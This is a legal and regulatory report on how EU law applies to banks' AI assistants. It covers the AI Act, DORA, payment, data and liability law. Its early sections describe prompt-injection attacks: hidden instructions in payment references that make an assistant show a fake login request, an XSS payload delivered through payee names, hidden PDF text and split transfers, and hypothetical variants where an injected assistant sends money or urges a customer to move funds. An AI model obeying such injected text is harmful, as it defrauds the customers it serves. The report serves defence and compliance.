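# Legal duties of banks that deploy AI assistants under EU financial regulation

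## How a bank's AI assistant can be turned against its customers, and which laws apply

Banks in the European Union (EU) increasingly offer customers AI assistants, built on large language models, that answer questions about a customer's account and sometimes act on it. No single EU law covers these assistants. Banks that run them must comply with the AI Act, which regulates AI systems in every sector, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the technology risks of financial firms. Payment law largely determines who bears the loss when money goes missing, and data protection, consumer and liability law also apply. Lawmakers drafted most of these rules with stolen cards or failing data centres in mind, so it takes some work to apply them to a program whose behaviour depends on the wording of the text it receives.

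The main security problem is that an assistant processes text written by strangers, such as the reference line on an incoming transfer. A stranger can word that line to change what the assistant tells the customer or does with the account.

AI is already common in EU banks, but the published figures cover more than assistants that customers talk to. The European Banking Authority (EBA) is the EU agency that develops common rules and supervisory practice for banks. Its September 2025 factsheet, *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector*, reports that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI of some kind and the other 8% were testing or discussing it. Of the banks surveyed, 55% already used general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in processes that involve consumers. That figure includes fraud detection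 and software that helps call-centre staff, so the share of banks whose customers talk to an assistant themselves may be a good deal lower.

The EBA has since asked more specific questions in its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which 85 banks answered early in the year. The questionnaire lists AI chatbots for customers as a separate item, and banks had to state which techniques they use for them, with agentic AI among the options. The EBA also asked which kinds of incident AI makes a bank more vulnerable to. One possible answer was disruption from a malfunctioning AI system, with prompt injection as an example.

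### The model, the data and the tools

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing. Given some text, the trained model calculates how probable each possible next word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In a chat, the text is the conversation so far and the continuation is the reply. A bank will usually obtain the model from another company, the model provider, and the EBA's factsheet lists reliance on third parties among the challenges of adoption.

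The model cannot access customer accounts itself, so ordinary software around it supplies the account data. When a customer asks for recent transactions, the software fetches the records from the bank's systems and assembles one long text, which engineers call the context. It contains the bank's standing instructions to the model, then the customer's question, then the records. The model continues that text with a summary, and the app displays it. The context can also include product documentation, account details and support content, according to Blue41, a security company that tested such an assistant.

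Many assistants also have tools, which are functions in the bank's software that the model can call, for example to block a card or add a payee. The model calls a tool by writing the function's name and the necessary details in a fixed format, and the software then runs the function. An assistant that can only look things up can still mislead people, but it cannot change anything. An assistant with a payment tool can move money by generating a line of text, unless the software first requires something the model cannot produce, such as the customer's fingerprint.

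### Why retrieved text can work as an instruction

The long text just described contains the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the transaction records, and the model processes all of them in the same way. Older kinds of software can keep commands and data apart. When a web shop looks up a customer by name, for example, the programmer can send the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never executes the name, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no separate input for data, so a payment reference worded like an instruction reaches it in the same text as the real instructions.

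Developers label the different parts of the model's input and train the model to follow the operator's instructions over anything in retrieved material. This makes attacks harder but still possible, because the priority is a tendency learned from examples, and some wordings overcome it more easily than others. An attacker needs only one wording that works, and can open an account at the same bank to test attempts.

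Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no right to instruct it. The injection is indirect when the text is hidden in data that the assistant reads, so the customer never types or sees it. Dang's *Prompt Injection*, an article for the Association of German Banks, gives the example of a website summary. The page contains commands meant for the AI system, and the summary then steers its reader to a fake site or asks for personal information. Blue41 lists many other places where a bank's assistant could encounter such commands, including payment references, merchant data, support messages, uploaded documents, emails and staff notes on customers. Banks had little reason to guard most of these against commands until a model began to process them.

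### Two attacks on European banks in 2026

Blue41 sells monitoring for AI systems, and its account of the first case ends with an invitation to book an introduction. The original version, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026), identified the bank as Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The current version describes the same attack but refers only to a leading European bank.

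In a controlled demonstration, the tester sent the customer €0.02 with hidden instructions in the transfer's description field, and had to do nothing more. When the customer opened the app and asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions, the software retrieved the records, including the tester's description, and the model followed its instructions. The customer then saw what looked like a request from the bank to log in again. The request appeared inside the bank's own app, and such a message can refer to the customer's real transactions, which the sender of an ordinary phishing email seldom knows. Blue41 reports no real victims.

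Bunq already had filters against such text. They failed, on Blue41's account, because the description looked harmless when a filter examined it alone. It contained none of the stock phrases of earlier attacks and became dangerous only in combination with the rest of the context. Blue41 and the bank discussed several remedies:

- passing fewer transaction fields to the model
- separating data from instructions more clearly
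- restricting the links that an answer may contain
- watching for unusual output

Blue41 then confirmed that the measures the bank chose had stopped the attack. It concluded more broadly that filters are not enough and that banks should also monitor how an assistant behaves in operation. Blue41 sells this kind of monitoring, but other sources also support its view that filters are not enough.

That support comes from *Banking AI XSS* (August 2026) by Positive Security, another security company. The company came across the flaw as a customer while trying out the new assistant of its business bank, which it does not name. The flaw was a form of cross-site scripting (XSS), a weakness older than language models, in which a website displays text supplied by an outsider and the browser runs part of it as program code. The tester asked the assistant to add a payee whose name contained such code.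 The assistant repeated the name in its reply, the app failed to neutralise the code, and the browser ran it. A filter had blocked one well-known form of the attack, but a rarer form got through within two minutes of the tester's first use of the assistant.

Code that runs in this way can do what the logged-in customer can do. In the demonstration, it fetched only the user's email address and sent it to an outside server. Positive Security saw the extra authentication that the bank requires for some actions as the only remaining barrier to going further, including emptying the account.

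So far, the attack required the victim to paste it into the chat, so the testers looked for ways to deliver it from outside. They hid white text on the white background of a PDF invoice. When the user uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, the hidden text supplied both the code and a pretext for repeating the payee's strange name in full. The testers also used payment references, which on European transfers hold at most 140 characters and exclude symbols that web code needs. These limits would very probably defeat the attack on an ordinary web page, but the model rebuilt the code from two one-cent transfers. This second demonstration is weaker. The testers were wary of sending too many suspicious transfers through a live bank, and they repeated some of the instructions in the user's own question, so it is unclear how often the attack would succeed against a customer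 who asked an innocent question.

Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026 and sent a reminder two days later. The bank replied within minutes and had a fix the same afternoon. The bank had at first classed the problem as one that could harm only the user who typed in the code, which overlooked the invoice and the transfers. After the fix, the app appeared to convert any code in the assistant's replies into inert text. That closes the route into the customer's session, but hidden text could still influence what the assistant writes. A bank that relied on this fix alone might remain open to an attack like the one on Bunq.

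Both attacks can start with a transfer of a cent or two, but they differ in what the customer must do, which matters a good deal under payment law. Blue41's attack works only if the customer believes a false message and acts on it, while Positive Security's requires only that the customer use the assistant as usual.

### One transfer, three outcomes

Variants of an invented case make the rules easier to compare. A bank in the euro area offers an assistant that runs on an outside provider's model. In December 2026, a stranger sends one of the bank's customers, a consumer, €0.02 with hidden text in the payment reference. The customer opens the app and asks the assistant for recent transactions. The variants differ in what happens next.

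In variant A the assistant has a payment tool. The customer asks for a list, but the hidden text causes the assistant to send €900 to the stranger's account. The bank's software does not require strong customer authentication, which means proof of identity by at least two independent elements from among something the customer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint).

Variant B is closer to the test at Bunq. The assistant shows the customer a request to log in again, with a link to a fake page. The customer enters their credentials there, and a thief uses them to take €4,000.

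In variant C, the assistant warns that the customer's account is in danger and advises moving the money to a supposedly safe account that belongs to the fraudster. The customer follows the advice and personally approves a transfer of €4,000.

Neither of the 2026 tests moved any money, so variant A and the theft at the end of variant B go beyond what the testers showed. The legal difference between the variants depends mainly on consent. A payment is unauthorised if the payer did not consent to it in the form agreed with the bank, and variants A and B raise the question of whether the payer did. Variant C is what the industry calls authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster deceives the customer into approving the payment. The customer's chance of a refund therefore differs between variants B and C, even though the sum is the same.

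### Regulations, directives and the authorities behind them

EU legislation comes in two main forms. A regulation applies directly and in the same words in every Member State, so a bank can read its duties straight from the text. A directive requires each Member State to achieve a certain result and to transpose the directive, which means writing it into national law. The refund rules for the €4,000 stolen in the running example come from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), but the customer would find them in a national statute, which in Germany is the Civil Code. National versions can differ in detail, and courts can interpret them differently.

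The EU is about to move most of these rules from a directive to a regulation. According to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026), the reform consists of a third directive, PSD3, mainly on the authorisation and supervision of payment firms, and a Payment Services Regulation (PSR) on users' rights and obligations, strong authentication and related matters. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in its briefing *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* that Member States will have 21 months to transpose the directive, while the regulation will apply directly.

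None of this binds a bank yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) found in the Council's voting results that the governments adopted both texts on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none. Parliament's economic committee followed on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) dates the final plenary vote to 14 December. The texts must then be signed and published before they enter into force. The PSR will apply 21 months after entry into force, and its wider check of payees' names after 27 months. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, a news agency report from the day of the Council's vote, instead describes a gradual start between 18 and 21 months after publication. If the period is 21 months, the new rules cannot apply before the autumn of 2028. Until then PSD2 governs all three variants, so a bank that designs an assistant now should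 expect it to operate under both regimes.

DORA already applies, and a bank would struggle to argue that its assistant falls outside it. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026) states that DORA's requirements on risk management, incident reporting, resilience testing and third-party oversight cover banks' use of AI systems. The EBA adds that banks must consider what the AI Act may require of them. It also recommends regular penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission.

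Several authorities share enforcement. The European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. National authorities, such as BaFin in Germany, supervise the others and usually enforce payment law too. The EBA seldom deals with individual banks. It issues guidelines that are not legally binding, but banks and supervisors must make every effort to follow them. EBA (2025) describes how the agency monitors new technology together with national authorities and consumer associations. The EBA and the EU agencies for securities markets and insurance also oversee the technology suppliers they designate as critical to the financial sector. Data protection authorities are separate and can impose their own fines. For the AI Act, each Member State designates market surveillance authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models.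 An attack through one injected payment reference can therefore involve both a banking supervisor and a data protection authority.

The table lists the laws most relevant to an assistant. Under the AI Act, a bank can be both the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while the deployer uses it under its own authority.

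| Law | What it governs | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Safety and transparency of AI systems, with duties that depend on risk | Providers and deployers of AI systems; providers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2024; duties start in stages |
| DORA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 | Security, testing, incident reporting and supplier contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) | Banks and other financial firms; ICT suppliers that the EU agencies designate as critical | Applies since January 2025 |
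| PSD2, Directive (EU) 2015/2366 | Consent to payments, strong customer authentication, refunds | Banks and other payment firms, through national law | Applies until the new payment rules replace it |
| PSR | The same conduct and liability rules in directly applicable form, with a new refund right when a fraudster poses as the customer's bank | Banks and other payment firms; some duties for telephone and internet companies | Not yet law; plenary vote listed for 14 December |
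| PSD3 | Authorisation and supervision of payment firms | Member States, and payment firms through national law | Not yet law; same timetable for adoption |
| General Data Protection Regulation, (EU) 2016/679 | Use and security of personal data, including account data in the model's context | The bank as controller; suppliers that process data on its behalf | Applies since May 2018 |
| Consumer law, chiefly Directive 2005/29/EC on unfair commercial practices and Directive (EU) 2023/2673 on financial services sold at a distance | Misleading statements, information duties, design of online sales | Businesses that deal with consumers, through national law | Both apply, the second since June 2026 |
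| Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853 | Compensation for certain kinds of damage from defective products, including software | Manufacturers and some others in the supply chain, through national law | Transposition due by 9 December; covers products placed on the market after that date |
| National contract and tort law | Compensation for breach of contract or negligence | The bank, the model provider and the fraudster | In force; differs from country to country |

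## Classifying the assistant under the EU AI Act

A bank's duties under the AI Act depend on whether it is the provider or deployer of the AI system and on the purpose it gives the system. Banks have light duties for most assistants they offer to customers, mainly to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. They have much heavier duties for an assistant that assesses loan applicants, but these will not apply until December 2027.

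That date comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems and relaxed several others. The regulation is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the text of the Act.

### Provider, deployer or both

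A bank is both provider and deployer if it has an assistant built on an outside company's model, gives it the bank's name and runs it in its own app, as the bank in the running example does. It is a provider even if it does not sell the assistant, because "putting into service" under Article 3 includes supply for one's own use. The consumer who chats with the assistant is not a deployer, since the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The outside company has a separate role as provider of a general-purpose AI model.

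A bank's status is less clear when it buys a finished assistant from a software company. If the vendor's name stays on the product, the vendor is the provider and the bank is only the deployer. If the bank substitutes its own name and the system is high-risk, Article 25 makes the bank the provider, although a contract can divide the obligations differently. Article 25 has no such rule for other systems, so the bank's status depends on whether it "had the system developed", which is hard to argue for a standard product with a new logo. The bank's status matters because the provider has the duty to disclose that the customer is talking to a machine. A bank can avoid the dispute by building the notice into the assistant.

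Article 25 also makes a company the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A bank could easily make the second kind of change by accident, for example by buying a general customer-service assistant and later instructing it to sort loan applicants. The bank would then take on all the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the vendor must help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Vendors have a strong incentive to include this restriction in their terms, so a bank should read the terms before it changes what the assistant does.

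Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on one's own examples, seldom changes these roles. The bank is usually already the assistant's provider. It could also become the provider of the modified model, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set the indicative threshold for this at a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a large model on the bank's product range and house style will use a tiny fraction of that amount.

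### Which uses are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first covers regulated products such as lifts and medical devices and does not apply to a banking assistant. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas. For banks, the most important entry is point 5(b), which covers AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud.

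The fullest official explanation is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. The general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of 2026. As of early December, the draft still appears to be the latest version.

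In the draft, the Commission treats the list in Annex III as exhaustive, so danger alone does not make an unlisted use high-risk. Creditworthiness means a person's ability and willingness to meet their payment obligations, and a credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Assistants that assess only companies' creditworthiness fall outside point 5(b), but sole traders count as natural persons.

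The Commission also narrows point 5(b) to credit checks for essential services. Its examples include bank accounts, ordinary loans, mortgages, credit card limits, payment services and temporary overdrafts that support a payment. Premium credit cards, leisure and travel loans and securities trading fall outside if the bank can show that it intends the system solely for such services. Point 5(b) itself contains no such limit, and the Commission bases it on a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles). A bank that treated its travel-loan assistant as outside point 5(b) would be taking a risk until the final guidelines or a court confirmed that reading.

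The exception for fraud detection applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose. The Commission's typical case is a tool that spots forged identity documents or altered income statements. Such a tool stays outside point 5(b) even if the bank later uses its findings in a credit decision. An assistant that checked payslips for forgery but mainly estimated whether the applicant could repay would not qualify. The exception does not cover anti-money-laundering tools, but they fall outside point 5(b) anyway unless the bank also uses them to assess credit.

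### Three assistants compared

Answering questions about balances, fees and recent transactions is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an assistant that does only this is not high-risk under that list. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether a multi-purpose system becomes high-risk simply because users can use it for anything. On the Commission's reading, classification depends on the purpose the provider has specified. The Act defines that purpose by reference to instructions, technical documentation and advertising, so a bank that invites customers to "ask our assistant whether you can afford a mortgage" may have unintentionally given it a high-risk purpose.

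Such an assistant may also help customers apply for credit. The Commission places outside point 5(b) a system that explains terms and helps applicants complete a form. It treats a system that comments on how particular answers may affect the chance of approval the same way, so long as the system takes no part in the formal assessment. This last example is borderline, because a forecast of approval is hard to separate from a judgement about the applicant. A cautious bank would confine the assistant to the bank's published lending criteria. A bank that wants a voice assistant to infer customers' emotions from their voices should also check the separate Annex III entry on emotion recognition.

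The second assistant pre-screens loan applicants. It asks about income, rent and debts, turns some applicants away, and labels the rest "strong" or "weak" before passing them to a loan officer. This is a high-risk system because the label works as a credit score. The officer's final say does not change the classification, because the bank still uses the system for the same purpose.

The bank might try to rely on Article 6(3), which exempts systems on the list that do any of the following:

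- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of completed human work
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions
- prepare for an assessment that someone else makes

The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly, and a system that recommends an outcome or evaluates the individual case does more than a preparatory task. The exemption also does not apply to any system that profiles people. Evaluating someone's economic situation from their personal data is profiling, so the exemption does not cover the pre-screening assistant.

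Having the assistant collect the answers while a separate model calculates the score would not exempt the assistant either. The Commission assesses components as one system if together they materially influence the decision, and it treats AI agents that work through linked actions the same way. An assistant that only checks whether a form is complete, and returns it if not, has a better claim to the exemption if the bank can genuinely separate it from the scoring. The bank would have to document its assessment that the exemption applies before launch and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

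The third assistant initiates payments. When a customer writes "pay my landlord €900", the model calls a payment tool. Annex III does not cover this. The Commission includes payment services among essential services, but this matters only when an AI system judges whether a person is creditworthy enough to receive them. If the assistant also decided whether the customer could overdraw the account to pay the rent, it would be evaluating creditworthiness and would become high-risk. Without that function, it has the same classification as an assistant that only provides branch opening hours, even in variant A, where it sent €900 to a stranger.

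### Duties that apply to every assistant

Under Article 50, the provider must design the assistant so that people learn, no later than their first interaction with it, that it is an AI system. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. A bank gains little from relying on that exception, since one clear line at the top of the chat removes the doubt. The notice would not have helped the customer in variant B much, because a customer can know that a machine is writing and still believe that a request to log in again comes from the bank.

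Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. For systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, this duty began on 2 December. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* notes that the extra time did not apply to the other transparency duties, including the notice to people who deal directly with an AI system. A bank that builds on another company's model will probably need that company's help with the marking, because some techniques work only while the model is producing the text.

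The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover both duties. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, but they apply only from their formal adoption, which had to wait for the translations. The duties have applied since 2 August regardless. The law firm William Fry's briefing, *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), describes the guidelines as the Commission's first comprehensive interpretation of Article 50, covering how chatbots and AI agents identify themselves.

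Staff training is the third general duty, and the 2026 amendment weakened it. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among the people who operate their systems. Under the new text, they must take measures to support the development of that literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The measures must still suit the context, so a bank whose assistant reads text from strangers would struggle to defend a course that never mentions prompt injection.

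### Whether an attack can amount to prohibited manipulation

Article 5 bans some AI practices, and one ban seems at first to fit variant C, in which hidden text causes the assistant to talk a customer into sending €4,000 to a fraudster. This ban covers AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. It applies only if the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to follow. Recital 29 counts damage to financial interests as harm, so a loss of €4,000 could well be significant harm for a consumer.

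The word "purposefully" is hard to apply when the fraudster uses the bank's assistant for his own purpose. Under Recital 29, the provider or deployer need not intend harm, but an intention to distort behaviour should not be assumed where the distortion results from factors outside the system and beyond their control that they could not reasonably foresee or mitigate. Hidden text in a payment reference comes from outside the system, but after the published attacks of 2026 a bank can hardly call it unforeseeable, and Bunq found measures that stopped the attack on its assistant.

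The 2026 amendment suggests that weak security alone does not breach the older ban on manipulation, which favours the bank. The amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and expressly extends these bans to providers whose systems foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban on manipulation has no such wording. This is probably the better reading for a bank that tested its assistant and fixed the problems it found. A regulator would have a stronger case against a bank that knew of a working attack and left the assistant running.

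### Additional duties for the loan assistant

A bank that builds its own pre-screening assistant must meet the duties of both provider and deployer. As provider it must, among other things, manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and check that the system complies with the Act before launch. For credit systems, the bank does this check itself, without an outside body.

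Article 15 contains the requirement closest to the attacks described earlier. A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err. This description fits prompt injection, although the article does not name it. For example, an applicant might upload a payslip with hidden text that tells the model to label the application "strong". Filtering uploads would only be a preventive measure, so the bank would also need a way to detect successful attacks and correct the decisions they affected. Article 15 requires security appropriate to the risks, so a single successful injection would not by itself prove a breach of the article.

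As deployer, the bank must follow the system's instructions for use, which in this case it has written itself. Article 26 also requires it to:

- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- ensure that the input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk and report serious incidents
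- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell applicants that a high-risk system takes part in decisions about them

Article 27 also requires the bank to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Since the 2026 amendment, the bank can refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the same analysis.

### What the model provider owes the bank

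Articles 53 to 55 govern the makers of general-purpose models. Each maker must give the companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as carrying systemic risk, must also test those models against attack, mitigate systemic risks and protect the models adequately.

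The documentation that the Act requires a model's maker to give a bank covers matters such as intended tasks, formats and technical means of integration, but the Act does not expressly list results of prompt-injection tests. Makers of systemic-risk models must document their attack tests for the AI Office, but the Act does not give downstream companies a right to see those records. Makers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to give downstream companies any of the listed documentation.

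A bank with a high-risk assistant has a stronger position because it and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply. The 2026 amendment expressly includes AI models among the things supplied and allows fines for breaches of this duty. Suppliers of many free, open-source components are exempt, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is unclear how a bank would obtain a signed agreement from a developer that simply posts its model online.

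### Dates and fines

The amending regulation, which delayed the high-risk duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to begin. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, and compliance without them would have cost much more.

| Date | What begins to apply | Effect on a bank's assistant |
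|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; AI literacy, in its original form | All three assistants |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model makers; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 | The model behind each assistant |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure that the user is dealing with AI; marking of generated text by new systems | All three assistants |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026; the new bans on intimate images and abuse material | Older assistants that generate text |
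| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties under Annex III | The loan assistant |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | None |

The high-risk rules will apply to systems already in service on 2 December 2027 only once their design changes significantly. The bank could thus launch the loan assistant in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules until its design changed significantly. Avoiding such a change is harder with a language model than with a conventional scoring formula, because model providers retire old versions and banks rewrite instructions and add tools. The amending regulation does not specify whether a new model version is a significant change. A bank relying on this concession would need a record of what it had changed and when.

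Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaches of the disclosure duty or of a provider's or deployer's high-risk duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect information. For a large bank, the limit is the higher of the two amounts. Article 99 sets no specific maximum for breaches of the literacy duty, so national law determines the penalty.

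### How the Act fits with banking law

Banks already work under detailed rules on governance, lending and technology. To assess how far the Act overlaps with them, the EBA compared the requirements for high-risk systems with existing banking and payments legislation, focusing on creditworthiness and credit scoring, and published a factsheet on 21 November 2025. *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*, a blog post by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions. The EBA considers the two sets of rules complementary, expects banks to need some effort to integrate them, and saw no immediate need for new or revised guidelines. It also states that the factsheet is not guidance, so a bank cannot cite it as proof that complying with banking law satisfies the Act.

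Under the Act itself, a bank that complies with the governance rules of financial services law thereby meets the deployer's duty to monitor and most of the requirement for a quality management system. It can keep the assistant's logs with the records that financial law requires. Article 15 has no equivalent provision. A bank can reuse its DORA security tests as evidence, but it must still show that the loan assistant itself withstands attack.

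### Why a payment assistant escapes, and whether it should

The EBA found that the laws do not contradict each other, but it concentrated on credit, so its finding does not settle whether there are gaps between them. The AI Act will set detailed requirements for how well an assistant that sorts loan applications must resist attack, but it sets none for an assistant that can move a customer's money.

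There are good reasons for this result. Annex III mostly covers decisions that shape people's lives and may discriminate, such as refusing a mortgage. An applicant may never discover that a refusal was biased, whereas a stolen €900 appears on the customer's statement. Payments also already fall under DORA and PSD2. A third set of tests and documents might add paperwork without much more safety, and Bird & Bird note that the EBA and the European Parliament (in a November 2025 resolution) both called for the Act to be implemented without unnecessary burdens.

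The recitals to the 2026 amendment, however, support classifying payment assistants as high-risk. In them, the European Parliament and Council list vulnerability to attacks by third parties among the risks that the high-risk rules address. A payment assistant that reads strangers' payment references is more exposed to such attacks than a scoring model that sees only figures from the bank's own records. Classifying systems by intended purpose also overlooks prompt injection, which makes a system do things its provider never intended. Cost is a weak argument against high-risk classification too, at least for banks. Mills cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems, which is small compared with the cost of building a payment assistant.

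The case for leaving payments out is stronger for variant A than for variant C. Payment law has an established remedy for variant A, but a refund is far less certain in variant C, so preventing the attack matters more there.

The Commission could add payment assistants to the list of high-risk uses without new legislation. Article 7 allows it to add uses within the eight existing areas, one of which is access to and enjoyment of essential private services. It would have to show a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Property is a fundamental right under the EU Charter, but the Act is built around discrimination and physical safety, so theft would be an unusual ground for extending the list. For now, a bank's duty to make its payment assistant withstand prompt injection has to come mainly from DORA.

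## Securing and testing the assistant under DORA

DORA does not mention prompt injection, but its definition of ICT risk is wide enough to cover it, because it includes any reasonably identifiable circumstance that could compromise the security of a bank's systems or services. After the attacks published in 2026, a payment reference with hidden instructions clearly qualifies. Such general wording is normal in the field. HCJP's *The Legal and Regulatory Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by a Paris committee of practitioners, academics and officials, describes financial regulation as technologically neutral and concludes that existing rules already apply to much of what banks do with AI. The European Union adopted DORA in 2022, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) contains technical standards that fill in many of its duties.

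### The board's responsibility and the bank's risk tolerance

Article 5 makes the bank's management body, usually its board, ultimately responsible for ICT risk. The board must approve how much of that risk the bank will tolerate, set the budget for security and training, and keep its own knowledge up to date. Board members don't need to understand how a language model works internally, but they should know what a stranger could make the assistant do and what harm could result.

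Under Article 6, the bank must document a framework for managing ICT risk and review it at least once a year and after major incidents. A control function with enough independence oversees the risk, and internal auditors check the framework. The framework must include a risk tolerance level, which for an assistant should be specific because testers cannot measure "low risk". For example, it might state that no payment leaves an account without confirmation outside the chat, and that no answer links to a site the bank does not control.

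The bank must also decide whether the assistant supports a critical or important function, because assistants that do are subject to stricter duties, such as weekly vulnerability scans and yearly tests. An assistant that explains fees probably does not, since customers can find the fees elsewhere if it fails. It is much harder to justify excluding an assistant that initiates payments from this category. DORA's definition also covers functions whose defective performance would materially impair the bank's compliance with financial services law, so the bank should consider what happens when the assistant works badly as well as when it stops.

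### An inventory that includes text from strangers

Article 8 requires the bank to identify and document its systems and data, the functions they support and their dependencies on each other and on suppliers. Under the technical standards, the bank must record each asset's owner, location and links to other assets, and whether the asset is exposed to outside networks. For an assistant, the inventory would list the model and its version, the standing instructions, the retrieval software, and every tool and data source.

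A bank whose assistant reads data fields needs a record of who can write to each one, although the standards do not require it. Anyone with a bank account can fill in a payment reference, for example, while product documentation can be edited only by staff. Article 8 also requires a new risk assessment after each major change to the processes or procedures that affect these assets. Connecting a language model to customers' transactions should count as a major change, even if the payment system stays the same.

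### Limiting what the assistant can read and do

Article 9 requires the bank to allow only the access to systems and data that legitimate, approved functions need. This is the principle of least privilege in the technical standards, which also require the bank to prevent combinations of access rights that could be used to get around controls. An assistant that can read text from strangers and send money in the same step has such a combination.

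The simplest measure is to give the model less data. A question about card fees requires no transactions, and a question about monthly spending requires amounts and categories but rarely the free-text description of each transfer. Blue41 recommends leaving these descriptions out of the context unless the customer's question requires them, as when a customer asks what a transfer from a relative was for.

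For those questions, the bank can separate data from instructions. Labelling the reference as data helps a little. In a stronger design, a model without tools reads the reference and returns only fixed values, such as a date or a spending category. A second model, which can call tools, never sees the original text. This makes the assistant less flexible, because a fixed list of categories cannot cover everything a customer might ask about.

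The app should also treat the model's answer as untrusted. It should display any program code as plain text and allow links only to bank pages on an approved list. If the assistant never needs a password, the software can block any answer that includes a request for one. These measures would remove the fake login link in variant B, but hidden text could still cause the assistant to tell the customer to call a fraudster's phone number.

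Ordinary software should decide whether a tool call is allowed. In variant A, the customer asked only for a list of transactions, so the software could have blocked the payment tool. When a customer does ask for a payment, the bank can require confirmation on a screen outside the conversation. The software should fill in the payee, account number and amount from the payment order itself, because an attacker may also be able to change confirmation text written by the model. Payment law adds its own authentication requirements. A confirmation screen would probably stop variant A, unless the customer approved the payment without reading it. It would not stop variant C, in which the customer has been persuaded to make the payment.

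### Detecting an attack and switching the assistant off

Under Article 10, the bank must be able to detect anomalous activity promptly, with several layers of control and alert thresholds that start its incident response. To investigate a prompt injection, the bank needs a record of the text the model received, the answer it gave, the tools it called and the version that was running. The technical standards require the bank to protect its logs against tampering and deletion. The assistant's logs also contain customers' account data, so the bank should restrict who can read them.

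Blue41 lists signs that an assistant may be compromised, including links to outside sites, missing information that it normally displays, and unusual tool calls or data sources. A bank could add an alert for near-identical payment references arriving at many accounts. The technical standards also require banks to analyse problems reported by users. A customer who asks the call centre why the assistant wanted a password may be the first to notice an attack, so the call centre has to pass that report to the security team.

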